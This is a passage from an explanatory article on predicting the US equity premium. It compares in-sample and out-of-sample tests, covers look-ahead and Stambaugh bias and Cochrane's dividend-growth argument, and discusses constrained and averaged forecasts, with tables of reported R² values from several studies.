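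Welch and Goyal show that changing the final year of the sample could determine whether equity issuing was a significant predictor. They describe a dispute in which one side used data to 2002 and the other cited work ending in 1999 and 2003. They also note that Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler had proposed the variable as evidence about how companies raise money, for which the in-sample relationship matters more than out-of-sample performance. Companies may time their share issues well even if outsiders can't use those issues to predict returns.

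### cay and look-ahead bias

The highest score in Welch and Goyal's annual tests belongs to a version of cay that no investor could have computed at the time. Lettau and Ludvigson first estimated how consumption normally moves with wealth and income:

consumption = α + βa·wealth + βy·income + other terms + error

The variable cay is consumption minus βa·wealth minus βy·income. When households consume more than their wealth and income predict, they may be expecting high returns, so a high cay should precede a strong stock market.

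A forecast from cay therefore needs two sets of coefficients, one to compute cay from consumption, wealth and income, and another to forecast returns from cay. In their out-of-sample test, Lettau and Ludvigson re-estimated the second set at each date but estimated the first on the full sample.

In Welch and Goyal's comparison, on annual data from 1945 to 2005, the gap between the two versions was nearly as wide over the last 30 years as over the whole test:

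| Version of cay | Out-of-sample R² | 1976–2005 | RMSE gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with full-sample coefficients | 16.78% | 7.60% | 1.61 |
| Built with data available at the time | −4.33% | −12.39% | −0.14 |

This error, called look-ahead bias, is easy to miss here because the predictive regression itself was estimated only on observations from before each forecast. One defence of the full-sample version is that households may know how their consumption relates to their wealth and income better than an economist with a short data series does. That could justify using cay to study whether expected returns vary, but it does not help someone forecasting from published statistics.

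Later data weakened even the in-sample evidence for quarterly cay. In Welch and colleagues' web table, which uses data to 2020, cay has a t-statistic of 0.51 and an out-of-sample R² of −11.57%. Its coefficient is positive in the first half of the sample and negative in the second.

### Newer predictors

After 2008, researchers proposed many more variables, often based on data such as options prices, short selling and company accounts. Goyal and colleagues retested 29 of these variables, taken from 26 papers. In their published article, which uses data to 2021, more than a third of the 29 were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample, so at most nine or ten passed both tests.

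Earlier versions of the paper were harsher. The abstract of a working paper by Goyal and colleagues, also with data to 2021, describes much of the literature as apparently obsolete and says that most of the variables had lost their in-sample support. The web table for data to 2020 is closer to that description than to the published one. In the table, only nine of the 29 newer variables have an in-sample coefficient marked as significant, and only three of those nine also have a positive out-of-sample R². The figures below come from the web table and may differ from the published article. Where there are two figures, the table lists two sets of annual results.

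| Predictor | Frequency | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | Annual | 12.82%, 9.61% | 16.68%, 12.49% |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | Annual | 6.37%, 11.91% | 6.85%, 4.86% |
| Bank lending standards | Quarterly | 4.52% | 2.61% |
| Investment to capital | Quarterly | 3.90% | 2.26% |
| Short interest | Monthly | 0.41% | 0.74% |
| Cyclical consumption | Quarterly | 4.30% | −1.17% |
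| Investor sentiment | Monthly | 1.04% | −1.24% |
| Factor from book-to-market ratios | Monthly | 3.79% | −2.21% |
| Variance risk premium | Monthly | 0.03% | −8.88% |
| Percent equity issuing | Annual | 3.70%, 7.96% | −15.68%, −0.32% |

Accruals, the part of reported earnings that companies have not yet received in cash, have the best record, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.68%. This means their RMSE is about 9% lower than the historical mean's. The coefficient is significant and has the same sign in both halves of the sample. But an annual series gives only one forecast a year, so a few good years can account for much of the R². A related variable from the same research, based on cash flows, has an R² of −7.34% in one set of annual results and 5.16% in the other.

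Fourth-quarter consumption growth also passes both tests, with strong growth preceding low returns. Stig Møller and Jesper Rangvid, who proposed the variable, argue in *End-of-the-Year Economic Growth and Time-varying Expected Returns* that only the fourth quarter contains systematic information about future returns. A regression that uses all four quarters mixes this information with noise from the other three, which would explain why earlier researchers had trouble finding the relationship. But with four quarters to choose from, one could pass by luck. If growth were useless in all of them and the four tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would be 19%. The variable's positive score in a retest with later data makes luck less likely but does not rule it out.

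The investment-capital ratio scored −1.77% on annual data to 2005 but 2.26% on quarterly data to 2020, though its coefficient in the second half of the sample is less than half that in the first. Lending standards and short interest, a measure of how many shares investors have borrowed to bet on a fall, scored above zero, but their in-sample coefficients were not significant. Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore such variables, because a relationship too weak to show up in the full sample gives little reason to trust the forecasts.

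A good in-sample fit did not guarantee a better forecast than the historical mean. Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt's factor, which combines the book-to-market ratios of many stocks, has an in-sample t-statistic of 3.44 but forecast worse than the mean. Equity issuing, the only predictor that succeeded in the annual tests on data through 2005, did worse than the mean in both sets of annual results. In one set, its coefficient changed from −8.05 in the first half of the sample to 2.03 in the second.

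### Skewness dispersion

A more recent candidate comes from *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns*, of April 2026. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is: a stock with rare large losses has negative skewness, and one with rare large gains has positive skewness. The predictor measures how much stocks differ in this respect:

1. For each of 6,770 US stocks, compute the skewness of its five-minute returns on each day.
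2. Each day, take the gap between the stock at the 75th percentile of skewness and the stock at the 25th.
3. Average this gap over the last five trading days of the month.

A wide gap precedes low market returns. One-month-ahead forecasts from December 2005 to December 2022 have an out-of-sample R² of 2.91%. Nine variants, which use other percentiles or the median over the last five days, have values between 2.31% and 3.97%. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact definition, but the ten results aren't separate confirmations because all the measures are nearly the same.

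These are very high scores for monthly returns. In Campbell and Thompson's model, an R² of 2.91% would multiply an investor's average excess return by about 3.6. The Clark-West statistic of 2.49 is strong evidence that the predictor contains information. It is less certain that its forecasts are reliably more accurate than the historical mean. If the forecasts vary about as much as the in-sample R² of 4% implies, the standard error of the out-of-sample R² is roughly 2.8 percentage points, which puts 2.91% about one standard error above zero.

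The data begin in December 2000, so the first forecasts rely on five years of returns. The running plot for one-month forecasts falls sharply at the end of 2011, during the COVID-19 recession and in 2022, while the plots for three and six months rise more steadily. Skewness dispersion predicts returns only in months linked to the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. The proposed explanation is that it reflects differences in investors' beliefs, which enter prices only gradually around major announcements. This is plausible, but the result still depends on only part of a 22-year sample.

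The study runs the same test on 50 older predictors. Thirteen have a positive R² at the one-month horizon, and nine of these pass the Clark-West test at the 10% level. About five would pass by chance if none of the 50 could predict returns. An index of investor attention has the highest R², at 7.35%. Of the 14 variables taken from Welch and Goyal, only the book-to-market ratio beats the mean, with an R² of 1.62%.

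### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

Three months later, another retest found nearly the reverse for the older variables. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 predictors on data from January 1996 to August 2019, with the first forecast in July 2000. At a one-month horizon, only the dividend-price ratio had a positive out-of-sample R², at 0.77%, or 0.87% when the forecasts began a year earlier. The p-values were 0.14 and 0.12, so neither result was significant even at the 10% level. The book-to-market ratio had an R² of −2.51%.

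Two well-known predictors thus have four sets of monthly scores:

| Source | Data | Dividend-price ratio | Book-to-market ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and Goyal | 1927–2004 | −0.30% | −3.28% |
| Welch and colleagues | To 2020 | −0.12% | −1.35% |
| *Skewness Dispersion* | 2000–2022 | −4.01% | 1.62% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1996–2019 | 0.77% | −2.51% |

The two tests from 2026 cover mostly the same months, but they differ in two important ways. First, their early coefficients came from different periods and were very noisy, because each test began with about five years of returns. Second, only Feng and colleagues scored forecasts for 2000 to 2002, when share prices fell after valuation ratios had implied low returns. Scoring those years may explain the better result for the dividend-price ratio, but it doesn't explain the worse one for book-to-market, which had also done well from 2000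 to 2002 in Welch and Goyal's annual test.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Over 17 to 19 years of monthly forecasts, the score of a regression whose forecasts vary as much as those from skewness dispersion typically has a standard error of two to three percentage points. With errors that large, none of the four scores from 2026 is clearly different from zero, so the studies contradict each other less than their differing signs suggest.

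Changing the date when forecasts begin can reverse a result, even with the same data. Welch and Goyal tested the annual earnings-price ratio on data from 1927 to 2005. It scored 3.41% when the forecasts began in 1947, which would have beaten equity issuing, but −3.15% when they began in 1965. With data back to 1872 and forecasts starting 20 years later, it scored −1.78%. A researcher could defend any of these choices, and 1947 was a popular one.

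### What publication does to the scores

Published scores are too high on average because researchers tend to report the predictors that worked and journals tend to accept them. The size of this bias depends on the test. A useless predictor tested over the same period as skewness dispersion, with as little initial data, has an expected out-of-sample R² of about −0.7%. If only the useless predictors that pass the Clark-West test at the 5% level are published, their average score is about 1.7%. Skewness dispersion scored higher, at 2.91%, so ordinary luck does not easily explain its result. Neither calculation accounts for unreported choices about how to build the variable or design the test.

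Nine of the 50 older predictors in the same study passed the test, and they show a pattern that selection would produce. Eight were among the 36 variables (22%) from articles published between 2013 and 2023, when researchers could already see part of the period from December 2005 to December 2022. Only one was among the 14 variables (7%) from Welch and Goyal, whose data ended in 2005. With so few predictors, the difference could be chance. The newer variables could also be better, since many use information that earlier researchers did not have.

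Retests such as the one by Goyal and colleagues reduce this bias but do not remove it, because their samples include the years in which the original researchers found the predictor. A failure in such a retest is therefore stronger evidence than a success. For example, if a variable scored 1% over the 30 years before publication and −1% over the ten years after, and returns were equally volatile throughout, its combined score would still be 0.5%.

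Only returns from after the original sample are free of this problem, and they accumulate slowly. The study of skewness dispersion appeared in April 2026, 39 months after its data ended. With 39 months of returns, the standard error of the R² would be about six percentage points, twice the effect the study reports.

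## Does failing the test show that returns cannot be predicted?

A failed out-of-sample test shows that an investor would have done better to forecast with the historical mean. It is much weaker evidence that returns are unpredictable, because even a predictor with a real and stable relationship to returns often fails the test.

### How often a real predictor fails

*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) compares the power of the two kinds of test, meaning the probability of detecting a relationship that exists. An in-sample test uses every observation to estimate and test the slope, whereas an out-of-sample test uses the earliest observations only for estimation. In the paper's simulations of a stable relationship, this loss of information made the out-of-sample tests less powerful at every strength of predictability and every sample split tried. The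 gap was widest when the sign of the slope was known from theory, because an in-sample t-test can use that knowledge, unlike the usual out-of-sample tests.

An out-of-sample test can need decades more data than an in-sample test to detect the same predictability. If a predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.5%, a one-sided in-sample t-test at the 5% level needs about 540 months of data, or 45 years, to have an even chance of detecting it. The out-of-sample Clark-West test with a 240-month rolling window needs more than a century for the same chance.

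Inoue and Kilian argue that researchers can search for variables that pass out-of-sample tests too, so they disagree with the many researchers who trust out-of-sample results more because they think these are harder to obtain by searching. Critical values that allow for the search restore the correct rate of false successes in both in-sample and out-of-sample tests. With two candidate predictors and these critical values, the one-sided in-sample test was still the most powerful, but the two-sided version was no longer always more powerful than out-of-sample tests with an expanding window.

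Hjalmarsson (2006), in *Should We Expect Significant Out-of-Sample Results when Predicting Stock Returns?*, simulated 50 years of monthly returns from a predictive regression whose slope never changed. The first half of the data supplied the initial estimates, and the forecasts covered the second half. With a slope typical of estimates for US stocks, the regression passed a 5% Diebold-Mariano test 20.5% of the time if the predictor moved very slowly and 5.8% of the time if it moved faster. These rates are low partly because the test is too strict for nested models. But they stayed low even with the true slope in place of an estimate, so the noise in returns alone can hide a small gain.

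Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, tested whether a genuine predictor would often forecast as poorly as the dividend-price ratio had. He simulated data in which changes in expected returns caused all the variation in the ratio, giving it a true annual R² of about 4% in the main version. He then repeated Welch and Goyal's test on these data, with forecasts starting in year 20. The regression beat the historical mean in only about 20% of the samples. It did worse than in the real data in 32% or 39% of them, depending on how slowly the ratio moved. The real ratio's failure would therefore not be unusual for a genuine predictor. Campbell and Thompson likewise report in a 2005 working paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period.

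Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, apply similar reasoning to the 46 predictors that Goyal and colleagues retested. They estimate that the average true R² is 0.14%. With 500 months of data, error in estimating the slope lowers the score by about 0.20 percentage points, so the typical score should be slightly negative even if the predictors work. The 0.14% estimate is biased upward, however, because their formula replaces negative estimates with zero. Even useless predictors with 500 observations each would have an average estimate of about 0.10%.

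Their stronger evidence comes from a trading strategy that does not depend on the size of the slope. Each month, the strategy compares a predictor with its past average and uses past returns only to decide whether a high value favours buying or shorting the market. Across the 46 predictors, the average alpha was 0.16% a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57. The gain from one predictor was small relative to the positions' target volatility of 5% a month. The alpha became statistically insignificant after the original studies were published. But it was similar in data from before those studies' samples, which is hard to explain if the original researchers had merely found chance patterns.

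### Out-of-sample performance as a check on stability

Welch and Goyal accept that in-sample tests are more powerful if the model is correct and stable. Their objection is that nobody knows this beforehand. They treat out-of-sample performance as a diagnostic for models that have already succeeded in sample, and therefore measure its power only among simulated samples with a significant in-sample slope. The table shows how often a stable predictor passed at the 5% level:

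| Predictor | All simulated samples | Samples with a significant slope | Passed on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 42% | 67% | No |
| Investment to capital | 47% | 77% | No |
| Net equity expansion | 57% | 78% | No |
| Percent equity issuing | 72% | 85% | Yes |

Even by this measure, a stable book-to-market ratio would fail one time in three, so a single failure is weak evidence. Three failures out of four are stronger evidence, because stable predictors would fail three or more of the tests only about 4% of the time if the results were independent. The true chance is higher because all four tests use the same stock returns.

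The percentages also make the test look better than it is. The simulations treat each full-sample slope as the true one, but slopes that attract attention because they are significant tend to be too large. Looking only at significant samples also raises the pass rate of useless predictors. If each test has a 5% error rate and a third of the useless predictors with a significant full-sample slope also pass out of sample, the 67% for book-to-market should be compared with that third rather than with 5%.

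Welch and Goyal add that none of their simulations did as badly as the real book-to-market forecasts, whose RMSE was 0.01 percentage points higher than the historical mean's. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that 78% of the simulations had a positive result, which leaves 22% that did not.

Welch and Goyal's argument about timing is more persuasive. If noisy coefficients were the problem, forecasts should be poor early in the test, when the regression has little data, and improve later. The real predictors instead did well early and badly late, even with coefficients estimated in hindsight. They point out that a test that gave later forecasts more weight would have more power and make the predictors look worse.

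Failures late in the sample are harder to blame on estimation error, but noise in returns can still cause them. In Cochrane's main simulation, forecasts made with the true coefficients did worse than a forecast of the true mean in about 28% of 30-year tests. The failures of the valuation ratios also shared a cause. These ratios implied very low returns in the late 1990s, but Campbell and Thompson note that the low returns did not come until the early 2000s.

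Welch and Goyal also ran the CUSUMQ test, a standard stability test, on data from 1927. It rejected stability for every monthly model and most of the annual ones. But the test tracks squared errors, so it can also reject stability when the market's volatility changes, even if the slope stays the same.

If a relationship did break down, investors can no longer profit from it, but an in-sample test may still be better at showing that it once existed. Inoue and Kilian cite a result by Clark and McCracken for a predictor that works in only part of the sample. With enough data, the in-sample F-test will detect it, but out-of-sample tests may not. The exception is a slope that reverses halfway through the sample, so that the two halves cancel exactly.

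### Bias in the in-sample slope

In-sample evidence has its own faults, especially for valuation ratios. A rise in share prices produces a high return and lowers the dividend-price ratio at the same time, so shocks to the two are negatively correlated. The ratio also moves slowly. Together, these features make the estimated slope too high on average. Write the return and the predictor as

r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + u(t+1)

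x(t+1) = c + φ·x(t) + v(t+1)

where u and v are shocks and φ measures persistence. A φ close to 1 means that x returns to its average very slowly.

In a finite sample, least squares underestimates φ by about (1 + 3φ)/T on average. It measures the movements of x around the average of the same sample, which makes a wandering series appear to return to its mean faster than it really does. When u and v are negatively correlated, the shocks that make φ look too low also make b look too high. In 1999, Robert Stambaugh worked out the size of the error in b:

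average error in b ≈ −(σuv ÷ σv²) × (1 + 3φ)/T

Here σuv is the covariance of the two shocks and σv² is the variance of v.

In Cochrane's annual data for 1927 to 2004, shocks to returns have a standard deviation of 19.6%, shocks to the log dividend-price ratio have a standard deviation of 15.3%, and their correlation is −0.70. The covariance of the two shocks divided by the variance of the dividend-price shocks is −0.70 × 19.6/15.3, or −0.90. With φ at 0.941 and 78 years of data, (1 + 3φ)/T is 0.049, so the bias is about 0.044. Nearly half of the estimated slope of 0.097 may therefore be bias, and the corrected slope of 0.053 is only about one standard error above zero.

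With 20 years of data, the formula gives a bias of about 0.17, which is larger than the estimated slope. The bias also affects out-of-sample forecasts, especially the early ones, which helps explain why the genuine predictor in Cochrane's simulation usually did worse than the historical mean.

The usual significance tests are also misleading. In monthly regressions on the dividend yield, they gave p-values of 6% for 1927 to 1996 and 2% for 1952 to 1996, but Stambaugh found that the correct values were 17% and 15%. Inoue and Kilian's finding that in-sample tests are as reliable as out-of-sample tests holds only with appropriate critical values. Welch and Goyal's in-sample tests account for the problem because their bootstrap preserves the persistence of the predictor and the correlation between the shocks. Campbell and Thompson note that this correlation is strong for valuation ratios but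 not for interest rates.

### What dividends imply about returns

After this correction, a regression of returns on the dividend-price ratio is weak evidence of predictability. Cochrane argues that researchers should not test returns in isolation, because the ratio must forecast something. In *The Dog and the Straw Man* (2020), he compares the problem to an urn that holds only red and black balls. A small sample may fail to rule out that a quarter are red, and also fail to rule out that a quarter are black, but both cannot be true. His argument runs as follows:

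1. A return comes from dividends and price changes. With logarithms measured from their averages, this means that the return is approximately dividend growth, plus today's dividend-price ratio, minus ρ times next year's ratio, where ρ is about 0.96.
2. If one regresses each part on today's ratio, the slopes must fit together in the same way: slope for returns = slope for dividend growth + 1 − ρφ.
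3. The ratio eventually returns towards a normal level, so φ is below 1. If the ratio were a random walk that started with prices at 25 times dividends, the one-standard-deviation range after 300 years would be from 1.9 to 336 times. Nothing close to these extremes has occurred for a whole market.
4. At the estimated φ of 0.941, 1 − ρφ is 0.093. If returns are unpredictable, the slope for dividend growth must therefore be −0.093. A ratio 10% above normal would have to precede dividend growth about 0.9 percentage points lower than usual.
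5. The actual slope for dividend growth is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.044. It has the wrong sign and is more than two standard errors from −0.093.
6. Movements in the ratio must therefore mostly reflect changes in expected returns.

To test this, Cochrane simulated 50,000 samples in which returns were unpredictable and dividend growth had the slope that the identity requires. The table shows how often the simulated slopes were at least as high as the observed ones, for different values of φ. The last column repeats the dividend test with the Treasury-bill rate subtracted from both returns and dividend growth.

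| φ | Years for half of a shock to fade | Return slope | Dividend slope | Dividend slope, excess returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.941 | 11 | 22% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 21% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 21% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| 1.00 | Never | 22% | 8.7% | 4.4% |

The dividend test gives stronger evidence because of the same correlation that causes Stambaugh's bias. When chance produces a high return slope, it usually also produces a low estimate of φ, and dividend growth in that sample is still predictable. The real data have a high return slope, a high φ and unpredictable dividend growth, a combination that rarely occurs by chance.

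The argument depends heavily on the third step. Hjalmarsson and Kiss (2021), in *Dividend Growth Does Not Help Predict Returns Compared To Likelihood-Based Tests*, show that the gain over ordinary regression tests comes from knowledge about φ. A likelihood-based test that uses the same knowledge but no dividend data is just as powerful. They also criticize treating the estimated φ as the true value. Cochrane replies that he reported results for many values of φ and that he meant to use the fact that φ cannot be too large. Both sides thus agree that a limit on φ matters, and the table shows that the evidence weakens as φ approaches 1.

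*That Is Not My Dog* challenges the argument on empirical grounds. The dividend-price ratio appears to have declined over time, so it may have no fixed long-run average. In longer samples, dividend growth is predictable and returns are not, though the results vary by period. This contradicts the fifth step, so Cochrane's conclusion is much better supported for 1927 to 2004 than for the whole history of the stock market.

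### Which test answers which question

The joint behaviour of prices, dividends and returns is the most direct evidence on whether expected returns vary. Cochrane's test of this behaviour supports the view that they do, if price ratios have a stable long-run average. Failed forecasts are weak evidence that they do not, because researchers may have chosen the wrong variable or had too little data to estimate its slope.

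A variable tracks expected returns if its true slope is not zero. If the relationship is stable, the most powerful test of this is in-sample, with critical values that allow for the variable's persistence and for the search across many candidate variables. The Clark-West test has less power against the same hypothesis. The running plot and data from after the original study help show whether the relationship has lasted.

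An out-of-sample comparison of errors, along with tests of equal accuracy at the available sample size, is best suited to determining whether an investor could have used the variable in real time. A significant slope estimated on the full sample cannot answer that question. Cochrane accepts Welch and Goyal's conclusion on this point. He believes that returns are predictable but that regressions on the dividend yield are unlikely to be useful for real-time forecasts, because investors estimate the coefficients so poorly. However, a failed test is evidence only against the forecasting method tested. Guo and Wachter's strategy used many of the same variables with more success because it took only the sign of the relationship from past data.

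## Do constrained or averaged forecasts beat the mean, and is the gain worth money?

Campbell and Thompson had earlier taken the sign of each relationship from economic theory and let the data determine its size, almost the reverse of Guo and Wachter's strategy. Constraints like this make several failing regressions beat the historical mean, but the gains are small and little of them comes from after 1980.

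### Ruling out implausible forecasts

A regression on a few decades of data can easily produce a slope with the wrong sign. In the early 1930s, earnings were very high relative to share prices, which should have pointed to high returns. But the estimated slope was negative, so the regression predicted that stocks would return less than Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson argue that a real investor would have ignored such a slope. Whenever the sign is wrong, they set the slope to zero, which turns the forecast into the historical mean. They also assume that investors rule out a negative equity premium, so they raise any negative forecast to zero.

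The slope constraint helps because, when the true slope is positive, zero is closer to it than any negative estimate. If a predictor is useless, half of all estimates have the wrong sign, so the constraint halves the expected loss from estimating the slope. If the predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.5% and the regression uses 240 months of data, the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in seven, and the constraint raises the expected out-of-sample R² from 0.09% to 0.17%.

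The floor on forecasts works in a similar way. If the true premium is μ and the forecast f is negative, replacing f with zero changes the expected squared error from (μ − f)² to μ², leaving aside the unpredictable part, which is the same in both cases. This reduces the error whenever μ is positive, and increases it only if μ is below f/2.

Campbell and Thompson tested both constraints on monthly returns through 2005, with forecasts starting in 1927 or 20 years after a predictor's data begin, whichever is later. The table shows out-of-sample R²s for some of their predictors:

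| Predictor | No constraint | Slope constraint | Forecast floor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.38% | 0.43% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | −0.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Treasury-bill rate | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19% | −0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Default spread | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% |
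| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36% | −1.36% | 0.27% | 0.27% |

The smoothed earnings-price ratio uses average earnings over ten years, because a single year's earnings can drop close to zero in a recession. Of the 12 predictors in the full test, five beat the historical mean without constraints and eight beat it with both constraints. Campbell and Thompson write that the constraints never make a forecast worse, though their table has a few declines of 0.01 points.

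The slope constraint involves a little hindsight, because Campbell and Thompson take the expected sign from the full sample, which a forecaster in 1930 did not have. This hardly matters for valuation ratios, because theory gives the sign without any data. Welch and Goyal note that the right sign is less clear for other variables, but they also find that the constraint rarely affected their results.

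### Taking the coefficients from a valuation model

For valuation ratios, theory can supply the size of the coefficient as well as its sign. Campbell and Thompson start from the Gordon growth model, which describes a company or market whose dividends grow at a constant rate:

dividend-price ratio = expected return − growth rate

Growth comes from the profits that companies keep. If they pay out a share p of their earnings and earn a return ROE on their book equity, they grow at the rate (1 − p) × ROE. Substituting this gives a forecast:

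expected return = dividend-price ratio + (1 − p) × ROE

Suppose dividends are 3% of share prices, companies pay out half of their earnings, and they earn 8% on equity after inflation. Growth is then 4%, and the expected real return is 7%. Subtracting a long-run real interest rate of 2% leaves an equity premium of 5%. If share prices double while dividends stay the same, the forecast premium falls to 3.5%.

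Campbell and Thompson forecast stock returns from the current valuation ratio, the average payout ratio to date and a ten-year average of the return on equity. They derive similar formulas for the earnings-price and book-to-market ratios. They use the result directly as the forecast, which amounts to a predictive regression with an intercept of zero and a slope of one. The forecast doesn't use past stock returns, not even their average.

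| Valuation ratio | Estimated coefficients | Sign constraints | Theoretical coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price | −0.66% | 0.08% | 0.42% |
| Dividend-price, plus growth | −0.05% | 0.20% | 0.63% |
| Smoothed earnings-price | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.97% |
| Smoothed earnings-price, plus growth | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.72% |
| Smoothed earnings-price, plus growth, minus real interest rate | 0.15% | 0.26% | 0.52% |
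| Book-to-market, plus growth, minus real interest rate | −0.45% | −0.45% | 0.24% |

Using theoretical rather than estimated coefficients raises the monthly out-of-sample R² for all 11 versions of the ratios, from a range of −0.66% to 0.32% to a range of 0.24% to 0.97%. Annual forecasts with theoretical coefficients also beat the mean, with R²s between 1.85% and 7.99%, but a few do better with estimated coefficients. For the plain dividend-price ratio, theoretical coefficients lower the annual R² from 5.53% to 2.20%, because setting the intercept to zero assumes that real dividends never grow.

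These coefficients are wrong, since the economy doesn't grow at a constant rate forever, but they still help because an estimated slope is usually further from the truth. Fixing the slope at b₀ adds (b₀ − b)²·v to the expected squared error, where b is the true slope and v is the variance of the predictor. Estimating the slope adds about s²/T, by the earlier derivation. The fixed slope is therefore better when b₀ is within one standard error of b, using the standard error of the estimated slope.

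The theoretical slope can therefore be far from the true slope and still beat the estimate. Suppose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5% and the earnings yield, expressed as a monthly rate, has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 240 months of data, the standard error of the slope is 1.6. A theoretical slope of one then beats the estimate if the true slope is between −0.6 and 2.6. Even with a century of data, the range is about 0.3 to 1.7.

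Fixing the coefficients seems to matter more than the details of the theory. The model predicts a real return, so a forecast of the equity premium should subtract the real interest rate. For smoothed earnings, however, the version that does this scores 0.52%, compared with 0.97% for the raw earnings yield.

The advantage over the mean also shrank. With theoretical coefficients, the smoothed earnings-price ratio scored 1.33% from 1927 to 1956, 0.51% from 1956 to 1980 and 0.01% from 1980 to 2005. In the last period, the constraint mainly kept the forecast from doing worse than the mean, since the unconstrained regression scored −1.06%.

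### Welch and Goyal's reply

Welch and Goyal accept that an investor can reasonably set negative forecasts to zero. They object that the regressions are too unstable to rely on, and that most are not even significant in sample. In monthly data from 1927 to 2004, the zero floor applied in 54.2% of months for forecasts from the dividend yield (dividends relative to the previous period's price) and in 52.4% for those from the smoothed earnings-price ratio. Forecasts of the premium from the dividend-price ratio were negative in every month from January 1992 on, so the constrained forecast was zero for 13 years.

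A forecast of zero can score well if the forecast it is compared with is worse. Many regressions predicted low returns in the 1980s and 1990s, when stocks did very well, so raising their forecasts improved their scores without adding information about returns. The cross-sectional premium's score is positive only because of 66 months between 1957 and 1963 in which the floor replaced the regression's forecasts.

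Even with both constraints, ten of the 18 predictors in Welch and Goyal's monthly test had negative adjusted R²s. Four beat the mean and were also significant in sample: the cross-sectional premium, percent equity issuing, the dividend-price ratio and the Treasury-bill rate. The term spread nearly did the same. All five did worse than the mean over the last 30 years, with scores from −0.41% to −1.09%.

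The two teams disagree most about earnings. With both constraints, the smoothed earnings-price ratio scores 0.43% in Campbell and Thompson's test and −0.48% in Welch and Goyal's. The difference likely comes from the data. Campbell and Thompson estimate the regression on returns back to 1881 and start forecasting in 1927. Welch and Goyal discard the older monthly returns because they distrust them, so their forecasts start about 20 years later and miss the Depression and the war, when valuation ratios did best. Adjusting for the number of coefficients does not explain the difference, because the constrained forecasts also had a higher RMSE than the mean in Welch and Goyal's test.

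### Averaging many forecasts

A forecaster can run a separate regression for each predictor and average the forecasts, instead of choosing one predictor and constraining it. In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) recommended this as an answer to Welch and Goyal. They argue that single regressions fail because nobody knows which model is right and the relationships are unstable. In their tests, the combined forecasts beat the historical average consistently over time, by statistically and economically significant amounts.

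Averaging works partly by pulling the forecast towards the mean. When all the regressions use the same window, each forecast equals the historical mean plus a slope times the predictor's distance from its own average. The average of N such forecasts is

historical mean + (1/N) × sum of [slope × (predictor − its average)]

Averaging the forecasts from N single-predictor regressions gives each predictor 1/N of the influence it would have alone. If the predictors are unrelated, a kitchen-sink regression, which includes all of them at once, would give slopes similar to those from the separate regressions. Averaging therefore shrinks the kitchen-sink coefficients by a factor of roughly N. Ridge regression, a machine-learning method, also shrinks coefficients towards zero.

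Take 15 unrelated predictors, each with a true monthly R² of 0.1%, and 240 months of data. The expected out-of-sample R²s are:

| Method | Expected R² |
|---|---|
| One predictor alone | −0.31% |
| All 15 in one regression | −4.6% |
| Average of 15 forecasts | 0.16% |

The average of the 15 regression forecasts in this example is more accurate than the historical mean, even though each regression alone is less accurate. The estimation errors in the 15 slopes are unrelated, so they largely cancel, and dividing by 15 makes the remaining noise very small. The average also misses most of the 1.5% gain that a forecaster who knew all the true slopes could achieve.

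If the 15 predictors were copies of one another, the average would be no better than a single regression. An exact identity shows why. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts around their average

If three models forecast 2, 5 and 8 and the outcome is 6, their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. The average forecast is 5, and its squared error is 1, which equals that 7 minus the forecasts' variance of 6. Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the models' average squared error, and the gain grows with how much the models disagree. This identity does not guarantee that the average forecast will beat the historical mean.

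The disagreement among individual forecasts seems to have shrunk. Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, found no evidence that combined forecasts predicted the US equity premium in recent decades. They identify a rise in the correlation between the individual forecasts' errors as an important reason. Regressions that penalize large coefficients and methods that condense many predictors into a few also failed.

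Earlier assessments were more favourable. Rapach and Zhou's survey, *Forecasting Stock Returns* (2013), reported that improved forecasting strategies beat the historical average. *Does a lot help a lot?* (2018) found that combined forecasts of the US market's excess return did consistently well even after the 1970s. The findings may conflict partly because a test period that begins around 1980 includes years that a study of recent decades would leave out.

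Results from Germany are also discouraging. Thomadakis (2016), in *Do Combination Forecasts Outperform the Historical Average?*, tested nine predictors of German stock returns on data from 1973 to 2012. The term spread alone beat the historical average in every test period, with an R² of 0.64% for 1985 to 2012, but the combinations did not beat it consistently. An equal-weighted average dilutes the signal from a single useful predictor when the others have no predictive power.

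Thomadakis also tried giving more weight to models with smaller past errors. Each model's weight is inversely proportional to its past squared error, and a discount factor can make recent errors count for more. Over a long history of stock returns, this weighting can have little effect because the models' MSEs are nearly the same. A model with an MSE 1% below another's receives only 1% more weight. A discount factor of 0.75 per month makes the weights more responsive, but it bases about two thirds of the calculation on errors from the latest four months, which are mostly noise.

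In *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, Faria and Verona (2024) combine forecasts in a way that allows predictability to differ between fast and slow movements in the data. They report much more accurate forecasts of the equity premium than standard combinations produce.

### Forecasts from option prices

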